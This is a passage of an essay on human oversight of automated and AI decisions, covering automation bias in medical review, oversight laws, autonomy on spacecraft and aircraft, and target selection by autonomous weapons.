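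GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer ones have not obviously removed the problem. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in a BMJ journal, says that AI systems alone can beat people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning, but that such studies don't reflect the full range of doctors' work. A doctor in a clinic has to get the relevant facts from the patient, whereas a written case gives them to the model.

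*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant that listened to consultations and suggested diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and used the assistant in a random selection of them. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of the consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. Doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, which makes it look better than it would in a normal clinic. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

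When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors who could see it agreed with it in 55.8% of cases. The doctors who could not see it still reached the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of cases. The gap might be due to chance. But doctors and AI seem to make many of the same mistakes, and doctors will not catch those mistakes when they review the AI's suggestions.

The best results come from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and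 it had no group in which the AI read alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists added.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with scans than with diagnosis in general because its work on scans is easier to check. A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on a mammogram by looking at it, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the trials. It also implies that review will be weakest on the kind of decision where people most want a second opinion.

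### When the AI is wrong and people follow it

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People act on bad advice, and they also fail to act when the machine gives no warning.

Dratsch and colleagues tested how bad advice affected 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

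In the break-even formula, *c* is 45.5% and *f* is 17.7% for the very experienced readers, so their review would reduce errors only if the AI was wrong more than 28% of the time. For the inexperienced readers, the threshold is about 50%. Real screening is surely not this bad, because the experiment's AI suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. Experience helped a lot in the experiment, but even the very experienced readers failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

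In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations, once with AI prompts and once without. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases on which the AI failed.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT on the test cases. Physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those whose advice did not. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't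 show whether they would have done even worse.

Doctors may be no more gullible about AI than about human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice did about the same damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from a trial in real clinics, where researchers could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the physicians weren't copying what the chatbot wrote, though it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

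### Laws that rely on review

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and official documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of them defines the word precisely.

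Green's first criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

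His other criticism is that the promise of oversight makes bad systems acceptable. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable algorithm can keep it by adding an official who signs the output, and the vendor can say the official made the decision. *Humanwashing* (2026) extends this criticism to commercial AI, comparing "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies use to make their products look cleaner than they are.

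The evidence about judges is weaker than it looks. Whether an override is harmful depends on the standard used, and a judge who detains a man with a low risk score may know that he has threatened a witness. It is harder to defend a judge who detains Black defendants more often than others with the same score. Green also reports a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child neglect by how likely the child is to end up in care. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Green's evidence predates current language models, but newer experiments have mostly had similar results.

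Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a similar case for medicine in The Lancet in June 2026. According to a summary of their article in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), they think human review of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. They say clinicians lack the time to question the output, and a single reviewer would struggle to notice that a system treats some groups of patients worse than others. Their article is an argument rather than a new study, and it seems too sweeping for breast screening, where review by radiologists is part of a method that works.

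These critics instead want institutions to do more of the checking. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification. Abulibdeh and colleagues want community bodies that can suspend harmful systems.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time had little chance of noticing how often it was wrong. A trial like this before adoption can reveal such errors, but it costs money, and a small town that wants to sort its housing applications may not be able to afford one.

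### Why reviewers let errors through

Attention declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. A more accurate AI may make this worse, because it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. A physician who checks 400 files a day will encounter four errors a day if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but only two a week if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Engineers who check large amounts of AI-written code presumably have the same difficulty. Abulibdeh and colleagues call constant human oversight "structurally unrealistic" in poorer countries, where doctors see very large numbers of patients.

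Time pressure matters most when the answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as independent checking gets harder. Non-specialists and junior trainees also agree with wrong answers more often than specialists do. An insurer that saves money by hiring generalists to review back surgery is therefore likely to get a lower *c*.

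Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Researchers in Poland studied 19 experienced endoscopists before and after their clinics introduced AI that spots polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared just three months before with three months after, so a change in the patients could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it is a serious problem for human review, because the reviewer's judgement is supposed to be independent of the machine's.

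Fear of blame also discourages people from overruling an AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she follows the tool, the patient may get an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and if the tool turns out to be right, she has missed a cancer that it found.

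Suppose a doctor expects four times as much blame for wrongly overruling the AI as for wrongly following it. If she wanted only to minimise her expected blame, she would overrule it only when she was more than 80% sure it was wrong. Some of this caution is good for patients, because a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy. But the part that comes from fear of blame isn't, and it will discourage her from overruling the AI even when doing so would be better for the patient. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable too, so the law doesn't always favour deference, though sharing a mistake with the AI may still feel safer than making one alone.

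### What improves review

**Selective referral** means sending people only the cases where they are likely to help. Suppose the AI from the start of this section, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, can pick out 100 uncertain cases that contain 30 of those errors. The same reviewer sees only those 100. She corrects 18 errors and spoils about three of the 70 correct decisions, so total errors fall from 50 to about 35, compared with 58 when she checked everything. She also has ten times as long for each case.

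The Swedish mammography trial took a cautious approach to dividing work between AI and people. The software scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, though they warn that these comparisons don't prove the division caused the improvement.

Selective referral does not catch errors that the AI is confident about. In the example, the 900 cases that nobody reviews include 20 errors. An autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease had a sensitivity of 87.2% in its main trial, so it missed about one case in eight, and no specialist reread the images. An organisation that uses selective referral should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases that the AI was sure about.

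**Independent judgement** means that the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, and the successful question-answering teams worked this way. It should make reviewers less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, and it keeps them in practice. But it takes longer, and it can't catch errors that people and AI share, which in the Spanish simulation may have been more than a third of the AI's mistakes. One untested explanation for the GPT-4 trial's result is that physicians clung to their first idea and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. If so, asking reviewers to answer first could raise *f* as well as *c*.

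It is less clear whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they had no significant effect in the older experiments. In the newer ones, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, and the averages don't separate that harm from the benefit.

Giving reviewers feedback on their overrides looks more promising. Most never find out whether they were right, so they can't learn when to trust the system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most had given participants no such feedback. People and AI together did somewhat better in the studies that gave it, though the evidence is tentative. An insurer could cheaply tell its physicians which of their refusals were later reversed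 on appeal, although patients appeal only some refusals.

**Planted errors** are wrong recommendations that an organisation deliberately puts in a reviewer's queue and removes before they affect anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in training. The experiments on radiologists and on physicians in Pakistan used planted errors to measure automation bias, but did not test whether planting them regularly corrects it. Regular planting plausibly keeps people alert, but it could make them so suspicious that they reverse more correct decisions.

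Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement, because the organisation knows the right answers and can estimate *c* directly. It needs a fair number of them for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The organisation also needs known-correct cases to estimate *f*, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

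## When should an AI act without waiting for a person, as on a deep space mission?

A person can correct an AI's mistake only if her answer arrives before the harm occurs. An insurer's physician has days to answer, but a flight controller on Earth may have less time than her radio signal takes to reach the spacecraft.

Mars is on average 225 million km away, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). (JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, runs many of NASA's robotic missions.) A radio signal covers that distance in about 12.5 minutes. News of a fault needs 12.5 minutes to reach the controller and her command needs another 12.5 to get back, so 25 minutes pass even if she decides instantly. Let *d* be the distance, *c* the speed of light, *t* the time she needs to decide, and *T* the time from the start of the fault until it does serious harm.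 She can decide what to do about it only if

2*d*/*c* + *t* < *T*.

Suppose a small meteoroid punches a hole in the cabin of a ship near Mars. A hole of *A* square metres lets out roughly 200*A* cubic metres of cabin air each second, so a cabin of *V* cubic metres loses half its air in about *V*/(290*A*) seconds. Air pressure is half of normal at an altitude of about 5,500 metres, where people who aren't used to it soon think and work badly.

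If the cabin holds 100 cubic metres and the hole measures 2 square centimetres, the crew has about 29 minutes, which leaves controllers on Earth four minutes to work out what happened and choose a response. If the hole is twice as large, the crew has about 14 minutes, and Earth's advice arrives about 11 minutes too late. Reserve tanks would slow the loss, but with a large enough hole the crew would still run out of time before a reply arrived.

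The answer also depends on the date, because the distance between Earth and Mars changes. ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* reports on a 2020 talk by Jeremy Frank, a NASA computer scientist, who puts the one-way delay to Mars at between 3 and 22 minutes. With the shortest delay, people on Earth would have 23 minutes to decide what to do about the smaller leak, but with the longest, their command would arrive 15 minutes too late even if they sent it immediately.

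Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, expects crews on Mars missions to face periodic communication blackouts of up to two weeks. During a blackout, a controller on Earth can help only with faults that take longer to do harm than the wait for the next contact, such as a slow loss of drinking water.

Even when Earth can't make a decision, it doesn't have to be left to an AI. A crew member could decide, or the spacecraft could follow a simple rule that someone wrote years before, such as "close this valve if the pressure drops". In *Space AI*, Wang (2025) argues that delay and uncertain surroundings make both manual control and rigid pre-programmed behaviour inadequate for many future missions. This is convincing for a rover on unfamiliar terrain, but less so for a task as predictable as closing a valve.

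### Spacecraft with nobody on board

A spacecraft takes about seven minutes to descend from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground. When Mars is at its average distance from Earth, the signal that the descent has begun arrives more than five minutes after the spacecraft has landed or crashed, so no controller can take part in the landing, however good her judgement.

As NASA's Spirit rover descended to Mars in 2004, strong winds pushed it sideways. Its landing system photographed the ground, used the pictures to calculate its drift speed, and fired small rockets to bring it within the 24 metres per second that its airbags could take. The software decided to fire the rockets, but people had chosen the landing site, built the airbags, set the speed limit and written the method of calculation. The system that landed Perseverance in 2021 had a little more freedom. It matched its photographs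 to an onboard map and steered for the safest spot within reach, but people had already marked the dangerous ground on the map.

A spacecraft in open space can usually stop and wait for help when something goes wrong, which a lander can't do halfway down. Most spacecraft carry fault-protection software, which watches for trouble and can put the craft into a safe mode, in which it stops its work, keeps its power and radio going and waits for instructions. The software's authority in that case is mainly to stop the work, which can give people days to deal with a fault that might otherwise have ruined the mission in an hour. NASA's Deep Space 1, launched in 1998 to test new technology, went into safe mode on 6 May 1999, and its team needed about a week to bring it back to normal.

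Later that month, NASA tried a more ambitious test on Deep Space 1, letting an AI system called Remote Agent run the craft for parts of one week. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes in detail how the system worked and how it failed.

People on Earth set the goals, such as spending an hour a day on navigation pictures and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A planning program worked out which tasks would achieve them. For example, the craft had to turn towards an asteroid before taking a picture of it. A second program broke each task into individual commands and sent them to the craft's ordinary flight software. A third compared the sensor readings with a model of the craft to diagnose faults. People could also skip the planner and send commands themselves.

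The test started on Monday 17 May, and the team soon faked a fault in which the camera would not switch off. Remote Agent tried several times to switch it off, then made a new plan that allowed for the extra power the camera was using. On Tuesday morning a real fault appeared. Remote Agent did not shut down the ion engine when it should have, because two parts of its program were each waiting for the other.

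Deep Space 1 was then 122 million km away, and a signal took over 13.5 minutes to make the round trip (Rayman, 1999, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*). But an ion engine pushes very gently, so a few extra hours of thrust put nothing in danger. The engineers could therefore spend much of the day sending commands to find out what was wrong before they ended the test in the late afternoon. A back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, then turned the engine off. People kept final authority over this AI because the harm from its mistake built up slowly. The same bug in a landing system would have left them no time to intervene.

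The engineers quickly wrote a repair, but the project chose not to send it because there was no time to test it properly. They judged the bug unlikely to recur, prepared a procedure in case it did, and ran a six-hour test on the Friday with the unrepaired software. The software handled three more simulated failures. It also lost a message about the state of the engine, so its record of that state was wrong for a while, luckily without consequences.

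JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) presents the week as a triumph, which it was by the project's own objectives. It also mentions that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. A fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 3,000. Even a long clean record therefore can't rule out a fault that rare, and it is weaker evidence still if conditions in flight differ from those on the ground.

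The team's more careful tests looked for the places where the planner was likely to fail. In a two-day test, the software might have to make a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. The engineers couldn't try them all, so they identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change and tried 88 cases around them, which revealed two new bugs. They also estimated that the planner would find no plan in time at about 0.5% of the possible starting moments, and wrote procedures for that event. Knowing roughly how often the system will fail, and what to do when it does, seems a better basis for trust than a long run of successes.

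### Who drives the rover?

Unlike a descending lander, a rover can stop. If Perseverance meets a rock it can't identify, it can wait a day while people look at the pictures. The main argument for letting it steer itself is speed. On 10 December 2025 it drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. If it had needed approval from Earth every 10 metres, with Mars at its average distance, the signals' travel time alone would have added ten hours.

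Usually, human drivers on Earth study pictures of the terrain and mark a route with waypoints, normally no more than 100 metres apart. The rover finds its own way from one waypoint to the next by comparing possible paths over the ground ahead and picking one. Mavrakis, Law and Shum, in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, describe this as autonomy under human oversight, since people set the goals and the rover reports back on its progress. That is a fair description of the route as a whole, but people don't make the decision each time the rover swerves around a rock.

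NASA (2026) announced in October that the Perseverance rover had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. The rover did most of the steering itself, according to *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself* (Farkas, 2026).

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude also took over the human drivers' part of the work. It studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and set the waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* stresses that an AI wrote the commands. But Claude wrote them on Earth, where nobody was in a hurry. JPL's engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

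The newest AI in this example had the least authority. The language model drafted a plan that people could reject, while much simpler software on the rover made choices that nobody could stop. That arrangement seems right, because the rover's software has a small job and has been driving for years, whereas the language model had a larger job and was planning its first two drives.

### When there is a crew

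Signal delay keeps people on Earth from making urgent decisions, but astronauts on board can still make them. If air is leaking through a hole of 2 square centimetres, they have 29 minutes, which may well be enough to find and patch it, or to move to another compartment and shut the hatch. A lander is allowed to decide alone because nobody is on board, and that reason doesn't apply to a ship with a crew.

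Mavrakis and colleagues cite research on the International Space Station in which a communication delay of only 50 seconds worsened astronauts' performance and mood. They want AI to help crews diagnose faults and revise plans, with the astronauts still making the decisions.

It isn't clear that current AI could do much more than help. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a system that divides the work of mission control during a spacewalk among several AI agents. The same researchers also tested general-purpose models on more than 600 spacewalk tasks. The models were good at finding the right procedure, but much worse at planning several steps ahead or handling the unexpected. A leak or a fire is the kind of unexpected event they handled badly, though newer models may do better.

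*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in systems engineering, gives two examples that help separate the AI's decisions from the crew's. In one, debris damages one of four navigation sensors. Anderson would let the AI immediately drop that sensor from its calculations, start diagnosing it and tell people on the ground. In the other, debris lies in the ship's path, and the AI finds a safe course that would add several months to the journey. Anderson would have the AI present several options and let the crew choose.

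The AI might be right both times. But if it drops a healthy sensor, the crew can probably restore it in minutes, whereas they can't replace the months of food used on a longer course. Choosing the longer course also requires the people on board to judge what the mission is worth to them, even with better navigation software.

An AI might still need full authority on a crewed ship in some cases. The first is when a danger moves faster than the crew. The limit is then the time astronauts need to wake up, read the alarm and reach the controls, rather than the radio delay. If a 100-cubic-metre cabin has a hole of 100 square centimetres, about the size of a saucer, half the air is gone in 35 seconds, which is too fast for a sleeping crew to respond. A system that shuts the hatch to the damaged compartment could save everyone on the other side.

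An automatic hatch could also shut someone in with the leak. Nobody can weigh that person's life against the others' in 35 seconds, so the crew and the mission's managers have to decide before launch whether the hatch may seal an occupied compartment. If they make that decision, and understand how the system detects a person and how often it gets that wrong, the hatch can be under meaningful human control even though no one operates it.

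A crew may also be **incapacitated**. If smoke has knocked everyone out, a system that waits for approval won't act. Incapacitation is hard to detect reliably, because silence could also mean a broken microphone. In one plausible design, the system asks for a response, waits as long as the fault allows, acts only to keep people alive, and returns control when somebody answers.

The remaining case is **too many faults at once**. Suppose a power failure causes 12 problems, each of which takes one astronaut five minutes to deal with. A crew of four needs 15 minutes. If several will do serious harm within ten, the crew can't handle everything. An AI could handle the problems that have a well-tested fix and leave the rest to people. Even then, whoever decides which alarms appear on the crew's screens has a good deal of effective authority, so the crew should help rank the alarms before they leave.

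None of the three cases gives the AI general authority to run the ship, and all of them assume that the AI still works. One astronaut or analog astronaut in Anderson's survey asked what would happen if the micrometeorite went through the server and all its backups.

### What astronauts say they want

Anderson sent her survey to 123 people at NASA in the summer of 2025. Of these, 73 belonged to the astronaut office and 50 were analog astronauts, who live in simulated spacecraft on Earth for research. Twenty-seven started the survey and 25 finished it. Of the 27, 17 had been analog astronauts and eight had been to space.

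None of them preferred a fully autonomous AI. About 59% wanted to make decisions in collaboration with it, and 52% wanted people to decide with AI as a tool. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.)

Anderson then described four situations of increasing danger. In the first, an AI manages temperature, cabin pressure and rations. In the second, it does routine checks. In the third, a device that removes carbon dioxide has failed, but its backup works. In the last, a micrometeorite has pierced the hull and air is escaping. Across the scenarios, the most popular role for the AI was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, though answers varied somewhat. Nearly everyone wanted people to be able to override it at all times.

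In one of the scenarios, 92% wanted the AI to be free of errors at least 99% of the time. That may not be strict enough, because a life-support system that makes 100 decisions a day at 99% accuracy averages one mistake a day.

The survey is useful because hardly anyone asks the people who would have to live with such a system, but it can't settle much by itself. Four-fifths of those invited didn't finish it, and people with strong views were probably more likely to take part. Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, which would hold only if the respondents were a random sample. Even if a random sample of 27 included no one who favoured full autonomy, about one in ten of the whole group could still favour it.

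The survey measured what people prefer, not whether crews or AI systems would save more lives in the fourth scenario. Pilots and astronauts might be expected to prefer keeping control. The experiments on human review suggest that a crew's override could lead to more deaths if the AI were better at the task.

Some of the written comments show the real disagreement more clearly. One respondent pointed out that current AI confidently states falsehoods, and that a human crewmate who did so would be removed by mission managers "early in training". Another would be more comfortable with a system that had beaten human performance, even if it couldn't explain every decision. A third thought trust would grow with experience, as it has for other autonomous technology that frightened people at first. These views are compatible if the first is about today's AI and the other two are about what would change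 the respondents' minds.

In another comment, a respondent said that their tolerance for risk depended on whether the AI's own action could injure someone or permanently damage equipment faster than a person could prevent it. The time condition leaves this out. *T* measures how long people have if nobody acts, but they also need to know how long they have if the AI acts wrongly.

One respondent wanted engineers to "freeze" the AI for spaceflight, so that the version on board would stay identical to the one on the ground. Similarly, Frank told ASU News in 2020 that NASA was not going to let its spacecraft learn in flight. But Anderson herself expects the AI to keep learning during the mission, with regular checks. The frozen version looks safer for anything that acts without approval, because earlier tests are weak evidence of how a system will behave after it has changed.

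### Split-second authority in aircraft

No crew has yet flown to Mars, but for decades machines on aircraft have had authority for a few seconds at a time. The systems described here follow fixed rules and are not AI in the modern sense, but they raise the same question of who should prevail when a person and a machine disagree and there is no time to discuss it.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio and issue an instruction to climb in one cockpit and to descend in the other.

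An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late that two planes were on a collision course and told the Russian crew of one to descend. Seven seconds later, that plane's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the crew to climb, while TCAS on the other plane, a cargo jet, instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided a little over half a minute after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

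The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level. He didn't know that a TCAS alert had just instructed its crew to descend. Germany's accident investigators found in their 2004 report that he had noticed the conflict too late and that the Russian crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. The investigators also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller gave different instructions.

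International rules now tell pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. In the few seconds before a possible collision, TCAS has better information than the controller and coordinates both aircraft, which two crews and a controller on a busy radio can't reliably do. Its instructions cover only climbing and descending during that short time. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre and may refuse it if it would endanger the aircraft. The rules therefore moved authority from a distant person to a machine but left the final decision with a person nearby, much as the time condition would suggest for a ship near Mars.

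Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighter jets with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes the controls, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can override the system, but a pilot who has blacked out can't, and blackouts are one of the main reasons for having it. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his jet went into a steep dive, but the system pulled it out. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots.

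Pilots had reason to dislike a computer that could take the controls during low flying or combat. The designers therefore made its first priority to do no harm, its second to stay out of the pilot's way, and only its third to avoid a collision. The system waits until it is almost too late for a pull-up to work, which is later than an alert pilot would normally wait. So if it acts, the pilot has very likely passed out or lost track of the ground.

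The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the same idea can go wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It was meant to make the new model handle acceptably in some unusual manoeuvres where the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

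Formally, the pilots could override MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew didn't know it existed. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds, while several alarms were going off. The later Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and cut the power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand.

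A simple comparison explains why the fighter's system deserves its authority and the original MCAS did not. Suppose a system acts whenever its sensors indicate danger, and the danger is real in a share *r* of those cases. Let *D* be the harm it prevents when the danger is real, and *W* the harm it does when it isn't. Letting it act is better than having no system only if

*rD* > (1 − *r*)*W*.

For the F-16, *D* is the death of the pilot and *W* is a few seconds of unwanted climbing, so the system would be worth having even if most of its alarms were false. For MCAS, *D* was small, since attentive pilots would rarely have got into the situation it guarded against. *W* was the loss of everyone on board if the crew didn't work out what was happening. MCAS therefore needed an extremely low rate of false alarms, which one sensor couldn't provide.

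Before regulators let the MAX fly again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never to push harder than the pilots can pull. These changes raised *r* and cut *W*, and probably did more for safety than telling pilots to be more alert would have.

### Earning a few seconds of authority

Before concluding that a person has no time to decide, engineers should try to create more time. Smaller compartments with their own hatches limit how much of the ship a leak empties. More reserve air and a safe mode both lengthen *T*. When people choose to leave themselves no time, as trading firms do by competing on speed, the shortage is a weak excuse for leaving people out of the decision.

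If there is no way to give a person enough time to decide, the machine's task should be narrow enough for people to define success and failure in advance. "Keep the wings level and clear the ground" is narrow enough, but "keep the mission on track" is too broad. Narrow tasks are also easier to test, since engineers can search for the conditions in which the system fails, as the Remote Agent team did with its 88 cases. A general-purpose AI model might do such a task well, but its makers would have to show that it does nothing else while it has control.

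The machine's mistakes should also be easy to undo or much less harmful than the danger it guards against. When they are neither, lack of time is weakest as an argument for letting the machine act alone. A gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a warship has only seconds to act, but if it shoots down an airliner by mistake, nobody can undo the harm.

Before an emergency, everyone involved should know whose orders take priority, and the machine should return control as soon as a person is able to take over. The second rule matters more on a long mission than in a jet because a fighter pilot recovers within seconds, while a crew that has let an AI manage its cabin air for six months may no longer know how to do it.

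On the ship near Mars, these conditions would let a machine stop using a faulty sensor, isolate a burst pipe or shut a hatch on an empty compartment, but not ration oxygen among the crew after the leak. Anderson suggests that an automated system might prioritize the mission's goals over the health of individual astronauts. It might also ration more fairly than frightened people would. But unless the air is about to run out, the crew has hours to discuss the decision, and the AI can use that time to work out the consequences of each choice.

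## Which decisions in war, medicine and court are reserved for people?

Lawmakers can usually settle in advance who should make a decision, because few decisions are extremely urgent. If a rule lets only people refuse coverage for back surgery, the insurer's physician has to form her own opinion of the case. If it only requires human review, she can read the software's recommendation and agree with it. If it only grants an appeal, she may never see the case unless the patient appeals.

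Rules also differ in how binding they are. A judge can enforce a statute, but a defence minister can rewrite his own department's policy, and a draft is not binding at all.

### How an autonomous weapon picks a target

Before launching an autonomous weapon, people give it a target profile, such as the radio signal of an air-defence radar or the shape and heat of a tank. They usually also set an area and a time limit. The weapon then scans the area with its sensors and attacks if its software finds a close enough match to the profile. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activated the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Israel's Harpy, a drone in use since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

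The Harpy doesn't need modern AI, and pilots choose the targets of many military drones by remote control, so those drones aren't autonomous. AI matters because it can help a weapon recognise things less distinctive than a radar, such as a lorry or a man with a rifle. It can also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

How often such a weapon hits the wrong target depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose it recognises 95% of army lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for army ones. Over a base with 100 army lorries and ten civilian ones, it would attack about 95 army lorries and probably no civilian ones. Over a town with ten army lorries and 990 civilian ones, it would attack about ten of each. A commander can therefore learn little from the weapon's test results unless she knows what else is in the area.

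### The Red Cross and the case for speed

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The ICRC worries that a commander can't properly follow these rules if she doesn't know what her weapon will attack. Suppose the weapon finds a tank three hours after launch, and a school bus has just stopped beside it. The tank fits the target profile, but the commander never considered whether destroying it would justify killing the children, because the bus wasn't there at launch.

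Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people, and A News reports that it repeated both requests in November 2026. It doesn't conclude that a person must approve every strike. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kinds of target and on the area and length of the attack. It also wants them kept to places without civilians, with people able to supervise them and switch them off. Like the fence around the driverless bus, these limits reduce the number of unexpected situations. A weapon operating for 20 minutes over an empty stretch of sea will encounter fewer of them than one operating for six hours over a suburb.

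The proposed ban on targeting people rests partly on the dignity argument and partly on a practical problem. It is illegal to attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but a weapon that recognises a uniform may not recognise a surrender or a serious wound.

The argument that people decide too slowly is strongest for defensive weapons. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a warship 67 seconds after it comes over the horizon 20 km away. A missile three times as fast takes 22 seconds, and a crew facing eight of those at once has less than three seconds for each. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can therefore detect, track and fire at missiles by itself. The crew watches and can stop it, but in a mass attack they would hardly have time to judge each shot.

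Attackers can usually choose when to strike, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for autonomy. They also want autonomy because enemies jam radio links, and a pilot who has lost contact with a drone can't approve its strike. This has been a serious problem in Ukraine, where both sides jam heavily. One compromise is for the pilot to choose the target while the link works and for software to steer the drone over the last stretch.

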